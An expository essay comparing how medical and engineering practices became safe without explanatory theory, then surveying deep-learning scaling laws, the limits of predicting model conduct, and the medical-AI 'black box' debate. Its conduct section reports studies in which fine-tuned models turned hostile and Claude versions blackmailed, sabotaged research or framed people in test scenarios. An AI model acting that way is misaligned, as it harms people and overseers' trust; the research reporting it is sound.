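Lithium killed people in the late 1940s and is now a standard treatment, although nobody has explained how it steadies mood. Doctors made it safer by changing how they used it. The other five practices also became safer without a full explanation, and eight conditions could plausibly account for this. None of the eight requires a theory of how a practice produces its benefit.

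### Stability, limits and margins

Past results are a better guide when the thing people act on stays the same from one use to the next. Engineers can still use Nikuradse's measurements of pipe friction because water flows just as it did in 1933. Patients vary more than water does, but human bodies have changed little since the first electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), so doctors can still use results from earlier generations of patients. Wear on sliding metal, however, can suddenly turn from mild to severe, and an engineer who relied on the early measurements would then replace the part too late.

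A limit on dose, load or speed keeps people within the range that others have tested. The usual ECT settings, for example, allow at most eight seconds of current. The Americans who sprinkled lithium chloride on their food in 1948 and 1949 had no such limit, and at least two of them died.

A safety margin helps when people have misjudged where the danger starts. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of a bridge with a safety factor of 2, which is designed to carry twice the largest expected load. Such factors allow for heavier loads, weaker materials, human error, a wrong theory of how the structure fails, and kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* compares safety factors to the rule of staying three seconds behind the car in front, which a driver can follow without knowing their car's exact braking distance.

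Replacing bearings long before the end of their rated life leaves a wide safety margin and prevents most failures. Lithium has hardly any margin, because poisoning usually starts at only 1.5 times the top of the target range.

The size of the ratio can mislead, however, because a margin has to be large enough to last until someone notices a change and responds. An airliner approaches the runway at only 1.23 times its stall speed, compared with lithium's 1.5, but pilots can see their speed all the time and correct it within seconds, while a patient on lithium may go six months between blood tests. People may also use up a margin, like the drivers Hansson mentions who went faster or braked later once they had better brakes.

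### Noticing trouble in time

A warning indicator is a measurable sign that changes before serious harm occurs. The best example is the lithium level in a patient's blood. Psychiatrists giving ECT have no equally good indicator for memory loss. They can test a patient's memory between sessions, but they can detect a loss only after it has occurred.

An indicator is useful only if people check it often enough. On the type of aircraft that crashed as Alaska Airlines Flight 261, mechanics measured the play between the tail's large screw and its nut. According to AVM Magazine, a trade publication, a new assembly has less than 0.010 inch of play, and mechanics must replace it if the play exceeds 0.040 inch. The NTSB, which investigated the crash, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the airline's longer intervals between these checks. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*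 adds that dried residue had plugged the passage that carried grease to the threads. Mechanics could therefore have pumped in grease that never reached the threads, and they would have had to measure the play to find out.

It also helps if harm appears quickly and people can trace it to its cause. Anaesthesia is the clearest case, because a patient who runs short of oxygen is in trouble within minutes, while the anaesthetist is in the room. Drug regulators rely heavily on doctors recognising harm in individual patients. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that the evidence for withdrawing a drug consisted of anecdotal reports in 72% of cases. Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal. A doctor is more likely to suspect a drug if an unusual illness begins soon after the patient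 starts taking it.

Slow harms are more dangerous because doctors may not find them until the damage is permanent, as can happen when lithium harms the kidneys. Even long use doesn't guarantee that doctors have found every serious harm. According to *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*, most of the drugs withdrawn after the alerts it studied had been on sale in Spain for decades.

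### Containing and reversing harm

If a failure affects only one patient or one part, people can learn from it before many others come to harm. A paracetamol overdose damages only one person's liver, so the two deaths doctors described in 1966 could serve as a warning to other doctors. By contrast, the failure of one nut on Flight 261 killed 88 people.

Separate parts can also fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. After the crash, the FAA ordered every airline with that type of aircraft to inspect the screws. AVM Magazine reports that two more aircraft had severely worn nuts, and both belonged to Alaska Airlines. Each nut wore out separately, but the same airline's maintenance programme covered all of them.

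Some harm is avoidable because people can stop the practice or reverse its effect. Inhaled anaesthetics leave the body through the lungs once the anaesthetist turns off the supply, and a machine can breathe for the patient in the meantime. Paracetamol has an antidote, though it works best within eight hours of an overdose. ECT is much less reversible, since a psychiatrist can end the course but can't restore a lost memory. Stopping a treatment can also cause harm, as when patients who stop taking lithium become manic again.

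The last condition is that trained people control access and keep records. They can turn away patients for whom a practice is too dangerous, and can find patterns across cases that nobody would see in one. Anaesthesia meets this condition best. Boxed warnings are the FDA's strongest kind of drug warning. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, counted 626 drugs that carry them, and some of these warnings call for specialist supervision or suitable facilities. They also cite evidence that doctors often fail to follow boxed warnings, so a prescription requirement is only a partial safeguard.

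In most countries, people can buy paracetamol and take it without supervision. Some overdose by accident, and governments have had to rely on smaller packs and weaker combination pills.

### The six practices compared

The table shows how far each practice, in its current form, meets the eight conditions. The entries are judgements, and readers could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Condition | ECT | Paracetamol | Lithium | Anaesthesia | Turbulent flow | Friction and wear |
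|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thing acted on stays the same | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Exposure has a limit | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A warning indicator exists | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm is quick and traceable | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A failure stays with one patient or part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
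| The safety margin is ample | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| People can stop or reverse it | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Trained people control it and keep records | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

"Partly" covers quite different situations. Doctors control access to ECT, but their records of deaths and memory loss are incomplete. Paracetamol has a recommended maximum dose that nobody enforces, and measuring its level in the blood is useful only after someone suspects an overdose. A pump operator can shut down a pipeline at once, while a pilot whose wing stalls has to recover in the air.

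Each "No" belongs to a practice that people still consider safe enough, so a practice can apparently lack an unchanging material, an ample margin or a gatekeeper if other conditions compensate. Doctors make lithium's narrow margin tolerable by testing patients' blood. Paracetamol users have no gatekeeper, but they have a wider margin than lithium patients, and hospitals have an antidote. Paracetamol still kills hundreds of Americans a year despite these protections.

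### Which conditions matter most

The history of a single practice is better evidence than a comparison between practices, because more stays the same. John Cade's first lithium patient died of poisoning under a doctor's care. Noack and Trautner measured blood lithium levels in 100 patients on similar doses, and none of them died. Doctors didn't know how the drug worked in either case. This suggests that an indicator matters a great deal when people can act on it in time. But 100 patients is a small sample, and by the rule of three, no deaths among them is compatible with a death rate of up to 3%.

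Containment matters because people who lack a theory often discover a limit only by crossing it. Doctors learned from patients who had taken too much that paracetamol can destroy the liver and that lithium can kill. Learning this way was tolerable because each mistake harmed few people and left time to warn the others. If the first serious failure had harmed every user at once, better monitoring afterwards would have come too late. Containment and an indicator that people can act on therefore seem the most important of the eight conditions.

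The conditions also work better if they don't all fail for the same reason. Hansson describes a chain of safety barriers, each independent of the one before. The Titanic's builders divided its hull into sixteen compartments and calculated that it could float with four of them flooded. They trusted this barrier so much that they provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Alaska Airlines had two barriers against worn threads, greasing and measurement, and it weakened both by doing them less often.

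This ranking is tentative because it rests on only six cases, while eight conditions that can each be present or absent allow 256 combinations. All six practices also turned out well enough to remain in use. Without failures for comparison, anything they share can look essential, including the irrelevant fact that all of them had users before 1960.

### Knowledge of how things fail

A rival explanation is that these practices always had some theory behind them. Physiologists knew that a lack of oxygen kills, and pharmacologists knew that the kidneys remove lithium. Biochemists worked out how paracetamol poisons liver cells, and engineers knew that overloaded metal breaks. On this view, the eight conditions were mostly ways of applying such knowledge. A blood test could not protect anyone until someone knew what to measure, and an antidote is hard to find without some idea of what the poison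 does.

The pattern of remaining harms supports this explanation. In both ECT and anaesthesia, people have best controlled the harms they could explain. Doctors largely ended the fractures from ECT, whose cause they understood, but not the memory loss. Anaesthetists have done more to prevent failures of breathing than the memory problems that some older patients have after surgery. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some harms may persist for another reason. Memory loss, for instance, may be hard to separate from whatever makes ECT work.

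Some protections needed much less understanding. Rumack and Matthew based the treatment line for paracetamol overdoses on earlier patients' outcomes, and test pilots find an aircraft's stall speed by stalling it. Engineers use safety factors because their knowledge of failure may be wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder whose calculations show that a new ship is almost unsinkable and that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life saved. He thinks a good engineer should still include the lifeboats, because the calculations might be mistaken. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that safety factors are indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

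But even a safety factor requires some knowledge of failure. An engineer who doubles a bridge's strength must know that weight could bring it down, and the extra strength may not help if the real danger is something else, such as rust. The rival explanation therefore seems largely right. These practices mainly lacked an explanation of their benefits, or a way to calculate the numbers from first principles. People knew much more about the main ways the practices could do harm, though they sometimes learned this only after deaths. The six cases are therefore poor evidence about practices whose failures nobody understands.

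### Practices that did not survive

The sample of six practices also has selection bias, because only practices that turned out well enough are still in use. These six could be the survivors of ten practices without a theory or of six hundred, so their good records are almost no evidence of how often such practices succeed.

From the 1930s, psychiatrists treated schizophrenia with insulin coma therapy, giving patients enough insulin to make them unconscious and then reviving them with sugar. Estimates of its death rate ranged from about 1% to 5%. Many believed it worked. In 1957 Brian Ackner and colleagues compared it with unconsciousness produced by barbiturates and found no difference in the results, and hospitals gradually gave it up.

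This treatment met several of the eight conditions. Trained staff gave it in hospital, they could usually reverse the coma, and a failure harmed one patient at a time. Meeting the conditions can limit a practice's harm but doesn't show that the practice helps. ECT came into use in the same decade and survived partly because it outperformed sham treatment.

Accepted treatments often turn out not to work. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* defines a medical reversal as a practice that doctors already use but that a randomised trial finds no better than an earlier or lesser treatment. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, identified 396 reversals. Doctors had plausible explanations for some of the treatments that failed, so this figure is not a failure rate for practices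 without a theory.

Morone and Woodhouse's *Averting Catastrophe* (1988) similarly asked whether the United States had avoided catastrophe from toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other risky technologies through luck or through deliberate protection. A good record alone can't settle this for a country or for a single drug.

### Drugs with known and unknown mechanisms

One way to reduce selection bias is to start with every drug that regulators approved, including those they later withdrew, and compare the drugs that had a known mechanism with those that did not. No published study appears to have done this, although there are enough drugs of both kinds to try. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classified the mechanism as unclear for 49 (8%) of the 583 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2013 to 2023, and for 12 (3%) of the 424 that the European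 Medicines Agency approved.

The closest available comparison is between drugs with a new mechanism and other drugs. Ikeda, in *Postmarketing Risk Evaluation of First-in-class Drugs in the U.S*, examined 264 drugs that the FDA approved from 2003 to 2013. Of these, 84 were first-in-class, meaning they were the first to work in a particular way. Ikeda counted safety withdrawals and important new warnings, leaving out allergies, liver injury and harms already known from similar drugs. The odds of such an event were about twice as high for first-in-class drugs as for the others (odds ratio 2.06, 95% confidence interval 1.20 to 3.55). After adjustment for other differences, the ratio was 1.87.

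Pharmacologists may understand a first-in-class drug's new mechanism very well, however, and still have no record of similar drugs to learn from. Part of the gap may also arise because a harm that doctors discover in the first drug is on the next one's label from the start. Ikeda's result is therefore better evidence for the value of experience with similar drugs than for that of an explanation.

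Knowing a drug's mechanism does help people predict some harms. In their study of boxed warnings, Bindel and Seifert found that drugs that work the same way often carry the same warning. For example, opioids carry a warning that they can suppress breathing, and ACE inhibitors, a group of blood-pressure drugs, carry a warning that they can harm a fetus.

But knowing how a drug works does not guarantee that it is safe. In *US postmarketed drug removals* (2026), Bindel and Seifert examined 166 drugs that had left the American market. Thirteen of them blocked cyclooxygenase, as aspirin does, and twelve of these left for safety reasons. The harms differed, probably because each molecule also has effects of its own. The researchers warn that such counts depend on how toxic a drug is, how many people take it, and whether doctors have an alternative.

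Researchers could make the missing comparison with the database described in *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL*, which records both mechanisms and withdrawals. They would need a large sample, because withdrawals are uncommon. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 22 (4.2%) of 528 new drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009 were later withdrawn. At that rate, about two of the FDA's 49 drugs with unclear mechanisms would eventually leave the market. Even if these drugs were no riskier than others, there would be about a 15% chance of four or more withdrawals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled withdrawal rate, researchers would need more than 200 drugs with unclear mechanisms. They would also have to allow for how long each drug had been on sale and how widely doctors prescribed it.

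## Which predictive laws deep learning has and where they stop

Before training a large language model, engineers can forecast fairly accurately how well it will guess the next word of a text. They are worse at forecasting which tasks it will be able to do, and worse still at forecasting how it will behave in untested situations.

### The case for a theory

As with turbulence, researchers know the equations of deep learning but find it hard to work out their consequences. According to Simon and colleagues, this is because billions of weights affect one another and nobody has a simple description of the data.

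Simon and colleagues nevertheless offer five lines of evidence that a theory is emerging. One is that researchers can fully solve some simplified networks. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues did this for networks whose layers only multiply and add. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and a pattern twice as strong takes about half as long to learn. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

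Very large networks can be easier to describe than small ones, much as a gas obeys a simple law even though nobody can follow its individual molecules. Researchers calculate what would happen if each layer were infinitely wide. In the easiest version of this calculation, the network's internal features hardly change during training, which is unrealistic. Other versions let the features change but are harder to solve.

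Deep learning also has simple empirical laws. Training reduces the error in steps, like someone walking down into a valley. If the valley's curvature times the step size exceeds 2, each step overshoots the bottom and ends further away than it began. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature often rises during training until it reaches this limit, then stays close to it. With a step size of 0.01, the curvature would settle near 200.

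The remaining evidence is that researchers have worked out the effects of some training settings separately and that networks with different designs often develop similar internal features.

Simon and colleagues concede that all this has had little effect on everyday practice. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind most language models, tested several variants of one of its layers and found some that worked better. He had no explanation, and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

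### Sceptics

Simon and colleagues also reply to people who think a fundamental theory is impossible or unimportant. They argue that networks are not too complicated for a theory, because it can describe overall quantities without following each weight. They can also point to methods that already save engineers money, such as tuning a small model in place of a large one, as evidence that theory is useful.

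The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram argued in 2024 that there may be no general explanation of how a trained network does its task. He trained very simple systems by making random changes and keeping those that helped. The systems learned their tasks, but in ways he could not summarise. He compared training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, which fit together though nobody designed them to.

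Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of networks, is sceptical for practical reasons. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he dismisses the field's earlier pursuit of near-complete understanding as useless. He describes one success with a much cruder method, subtracting a model's internal activity on one prompt from its activity on another. His team had announced its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

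These sceptics and Simon's group could all be right, because they are largely discussing different things. Wolfram and Nanda doubt that people can fully explain what a particular trained network does. Simon and colleagues mainly want to predict overall statistics of training, and they prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees about the worst one. Their theory could therefore succeed without predicting when a particular model will do something dangerous.

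### Scaling laws

The most useful laws in deep learning are scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power. For language models, engineers call this error the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) that appears in a test text, averaged over all the tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.3.

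In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The computing needed is roughly proportional to N × D. The table applies the formula to three models. A model that gave every correct token the probability in the last column would have the predicted loss.

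| Weights | Training tokens | Relative computing | Predicted loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.91 | 14.8% |

Each hundredfold increase in computing roughly halves the gap between the loss and 1.69, the formula's estimate of how unpredictable the text would be even to a perfect model.

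Engineers can use such a formula to plan a training run they can afford only once. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much computation.

A scaling law can also mislead. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, published an influential early version. It implied that engineers with ten times the computing power should make the model about five times larger but less than double the data. Hoffmann's team found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They trained a model of 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed a model four times its size trained with about the same computing power but much less data. Other researchers later traced much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team had counted weights and trained its smaller models.

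Nobody can yet derive the exponents in Hoffmann's formula, 0.34 and 0.28, in advance for a realistic model. They are also hard to fit reliably. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted some of Hoffmann's data in 2024, they got 0.37 for the data exponent instead of 0.28.

In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed one explanation for why the laws take this form. They suggested that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. Suppose the model needs the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to 1 ÷ k^(1 + a). After it has learned n skills, the combined frequency of all the others is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ n^a. If larger models learn proportionally more skills, the loss follows a scaling law with exponent a. But to calculate the exponent in advance, researchers would have to list the skills involved in language and count how often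 each occurs. Simon and colleagues still count predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Theory has helped more with choosing training settings. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high can make training fail. The best rate normally changes with the size of the model, and engineers can't afford to train a huge model many times to find it.

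Calculations for very wide networks show how to adjust the learning rate when the width changes. Each unit adds up signals from all the units in the previous layer. When training adjusts the connections between them in a consistent direction, the effects add up, so the same adjustment changes the sum 16 times as much in a layer 16 times as wide. Engineers can keep the change the same by making each adjustment a sixteenth as large. If the best learning rate is 0.01 for inner layers 256 units wide, it should be about 0.0006 for layers 4,096 units wide. This rule applies to the usual training methods for language models, and other parts of the network need different corrections.

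In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tested the full set of corrections. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than OpenAI's published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model once.

This method comes close to what an explanatory theory should provide, since researchers derived it and can say why it works, but it doesn't cover every change. For networks with more layers, two calculations lead to different corrections, and Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which matters more. Small experiments can also mislead researchers about new training methods. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little or even do harm in small models but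 help a great deal in large ones.

### The change in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released previously secret data about its models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports their loss on text from the company's own code after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to 2022. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year until then and by about 17% a year afterwards.

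Hoffmann's formula doesn't predict this, since it implies that the loss should fall more and more slowly as computing grows steadily. But the formula's constants apply only to one way of training, and engineers can change them by finding a better method. OpenAI may have found such methods unusually quickly in 2026.

OpenAI may also have been catching up. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. The earlier data fit this explanation. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The loss of models from Anthropic, a rival company, had kept falling during those years, and the decline sped up less clearly in 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår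 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the bend comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, though he doubts it.

Pachocki wants companies to use loss as a shared measure of progress, and eventually to agree on limits based on it. One obstacle is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a word a probability of one quarter. One model treats the word as a single token, so its loss is 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its loss per token is 0.69, although its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that a simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look further ahead than they are.

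### From loss to abilities

Pachocki expects models to gain "transformative capabilities" when their loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." That range corresponds to a change in probability from 49.7% to 50.7%. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

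One reason is that companies train models further after pretraining. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss doesn't reflect this stage. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

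Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this effect in models whose weights are public. Among models with the same loss, scores on an index that combines many tests still rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (confidence interval 35 to 75%). He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' secret models.

Test scores are hard to predict from the loss, even before reinforcement learning. A model that gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 40% will choose correctly if the wrong answers get 30%, 20% and 10%, but not if one of them gets 50%. On long tasks, small improvements at each step multiply. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 80% to 98% raises its success rate on a ten-step task from 11% to 82%. Someone who saw only the result of the whole task might think the ability had appeared suddenly.

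Some forecasts have nevertheless been accurate. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models to predict the scores of two larger ones on eight tests. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four tests and off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier results and found that test scores followed a simple scaling law only 39% of the time. Seemingly minor changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

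Forecasters can also extend the trend in scores over time. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used models' release dates to predict a general ability score, and from that score predicted results on particular tests. In February 2025 it forecast that by the start of 2026 the best systems would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The best published scores by then were around 81%, so the forecast was fairly good. However, this method works only for abilities that someone has already begun to test.

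### Conduct

Predicting how a model will behave is harder than predicting what it can do. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, none of which mentioned ethics or politics. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of unrelated test questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

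The team also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests that gave an innocent reason for it, such as a computer security class. That model did not become hostile, so the code alone could not explain the change. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and they rated the real ones very surprising.

Later in 2025 a team at OpenAI found patterns of internal activity that resembled a villainous character. These patterns increased after such training, and the team could use them to control the hostility. This is a partial mechanism, but researchers found it only after they knew about the behaviour.

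Training a model to behave well can have the opposite problem of changing its behavior too little. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional situations that had tempted Anthropic's model Claude to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. One version of Claude did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Adding the AI's ethical reasons to the examples lowered it to about 3%, and using more of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

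These models did much better on the test, but not on separate checks for other kinds of misconduct. A different set of examples showed an AI advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma. Training on these reduced misconduct on the original test by about the same amount, with less than a twenty-fifth as much text, and also improved results on the separate checks.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that explanations teach a model principles it can apply elsewhere. The experiments support this, but the researchers found the rule by trying many kinds of training data on a few versions of Claude. Nobody can use it to calculate how far good behaviour will spread in the next model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical training in good behaviour could still end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained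 on earlier.

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how the company's models work internally, still described this as a problem. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that training of this kind "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team has also moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work, towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

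At least one promising formula predicts how models behave. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each request in a sample. They used the highest of these probabilities to estimate how high the probability would go in a much larger set of requests, and some forecasts held for sets up to a thousand times as large. But the method assumes that future requests will be like those in the sample. It can't predict what happens when people use the model in a new way or when a company trains it further.

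### Formulas and mechanisms in deep learning

As with the six older practices, we can ask of neural networks whether a formula predicts a new case and whether researchers agree on the mechanism. The answers differ from one property of a network to another.

| Property | Formula for a new case? | Agreed mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | Yes, if the training method stays the same | Partly, but nobody can derive the exponents |
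| Learning rate for a wider network | Yes | Largely |
| Score on an existing test | Sometimes | No |
| Conduct in a new kind of situation | No | No |

For average error, deep learning resembles pipe flow. For conduct, it is closer to lithium's effect on mood.

Better scaling laws would not necessarily help predict a model's behavior, because they predict average loss, which rare failures can leave almost unchanged. If a model handles one in 10,000 equally long texts so badly that its loss on that text is higher by 1, its average loss rises by only 0.0001. OpenAI's average loss was changing by about 200 times that much each year even before 2026. A company could therefore predict its next model's loss almost perfectly and still not know what the model would do in that one case.

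## The argument that medicine already accepts black boxes

Many defenders of medical AI argue that doctors already rely on things nobody can explain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote the cardiologist Eric Topol, who writes that "we already accept black boxes in medicine" and gives electroconvulsive therapy as an example. If the argument is sound, doctors could use a neural network even though nobody can explain its behaviour. It has two premises and a conclusion:

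1. Doctors are right to use a treatment that nobody can explain if careful tests have shown that it works.
2. An AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow is like such a treatment in every way that matters here.
3. Doctors would therefore be right to use the system if careful tests had shown that it works.

The first premise is hard to reject without also rejecting lithium and general anaesthesia, although doctors using those treatments knew a good deal about how they do harm. Most of the dispute is about the comparison in the second premise.

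### London's case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London published the best-known version of the argument in 2019. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable. They identified London as a figurehead for one side and found no sign that the two sides were converging.

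London starts from the common expectation that experts can explain their decisions. Structural engineers usually can, because they know nearly everything that determines whether a bridge will stand. Doctors know far less about the body. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century, and lithium for half a century, without knowing how either drug worked. Their theories are also poor guides to what will work, since about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. London concludes that the result of a well-run trial is often more reliable than the theory meant to explain it.

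He adds that plausible theories have harmed patients. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. They believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. In 1971 American researchers began a trial that compared this operation with less extensive surgery in 1,665 women. After 25 years they found no significant difference in survival.

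Later, doctors gave some women with advanced breast cancer such high doses of chemotherapy that the drugs destroyed their bone marrow. The doctors then restored the marrow with cells collected beforehand. Higher doses kill more cancer cells, so the treatment seemed likely to help. In a trial published in 2000, 32% of the women who had the high-dose treatment were alive after three years, compared with 38% of those who had ordinary chemotherapy.

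These cases are good reasons to test treatments, but they don't show that explanations are worthless. The doctors relied on a theory before anyone had tested the treatment properly, and doctors today could make the same mistake by relying on an untested AI system.

London's case for accuracy is strongest when a hospital has to choose between two tested systems. Suppose 100 people in a screening programme have cancer. An opaque system finds 95 of them, and a simpler one that doctors can follow finds 90. A hospital that picks the simpler system misses five more cancers. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something that makes up for such losses.

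### London's condition

London would allow an opaque system only for the specific tasks on which someone has tested its accuracy, an important condition that summaries of this argument often leave out. Regulators would list those tasks, much as a drug's label lists the illnesses the drug treats. Developers would test the system on data from several places and look for conditions in which it fails. Researchers would then compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

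Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, which was correct, but only because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the ratings to decide whom to send home could have put these patients in great danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

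London replies that the network did what it was trained to do, which was predict who would die under ordinary care. Nobody had tested whether it could identify who needed care most. This is right, but someone still has to notice that the two tasks differ. Caruana's team noticed because a simpler model, trained on the same data, had produced a readable rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Explanations can therefore help people apply London's condition, even if the condition doesn't require them.

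### Unexplained treatments and unexplained recommendations

The comparison with drugs conflates two kinds of ignorance that can occur separately. Researchers may not know why a treatment works, and a doctor may not know why a system recommended it for a particular patient.

| | The doctor knows the reasons for the recommendation | The doctor doesn't know the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers know how the drug works | A doctor prescribes aspirin after a heart attack | An opaque system recommends aspirin |
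| Researchers don't know how the drug works | A psychiatrist prescribes lithium for bipolar disorder | An opaque system recommends lithium |

Evidence about a drug doesn't show whether a system recommends it to the right people. Suppose researchers establish, without knowing how a drug works, that it helps 60% of patients with one illness and nobody with another that looks similar. If a system can't tell the illnesses apart, and half the patients have each, only 30% of those who take the drug on its advice will benefit. Researchers can test the drug against a placebo, but to test the system they have to compare patients whose doctors receive its advice with patients whose doctors don't.

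Lithium and aspirin are therefore precedents for unexplained treatments, but not for unexplained recommendations. London offers doctors' own judgement as a better precedent for those. Doctors often decide how a patient's age or other illnesses should change a treatment, and they can't always explain how they decided. Blackman and Veerapen suggest another precedent, the guidelines that doctors consult, because about half of their recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. Blackman and Veerapen reject the popular comparison with MRI scanners, since the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand how the machines work.

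These precedents are closer but imperfect. A doctor can question a colleague, although people are often wrong about their own reasons. Doctors also have some idea of the mistakes a tired or inexperienced colleague might make, whereas a neural network can make mistakes that no person would. *Lost in digitalization* (Stier, 2026) mentions image classifiers that mistook a squirrel for a sea lion and a dragonfly for a manhole cover.

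### Chan's reply about lithium

The philosopher Berman Chan argued in 2023 that the comparison with lithium fails because of what the prescribing doctor knows. A psychiatrist can look up who took part in the lithium trials and how many improved. If the patient's age or ethnic group was hardly represented, the psychiatrist can decide against the drug. A doctor given a black-box recommendation may know how often the system is right, but not which facts about the patient led to its advice.

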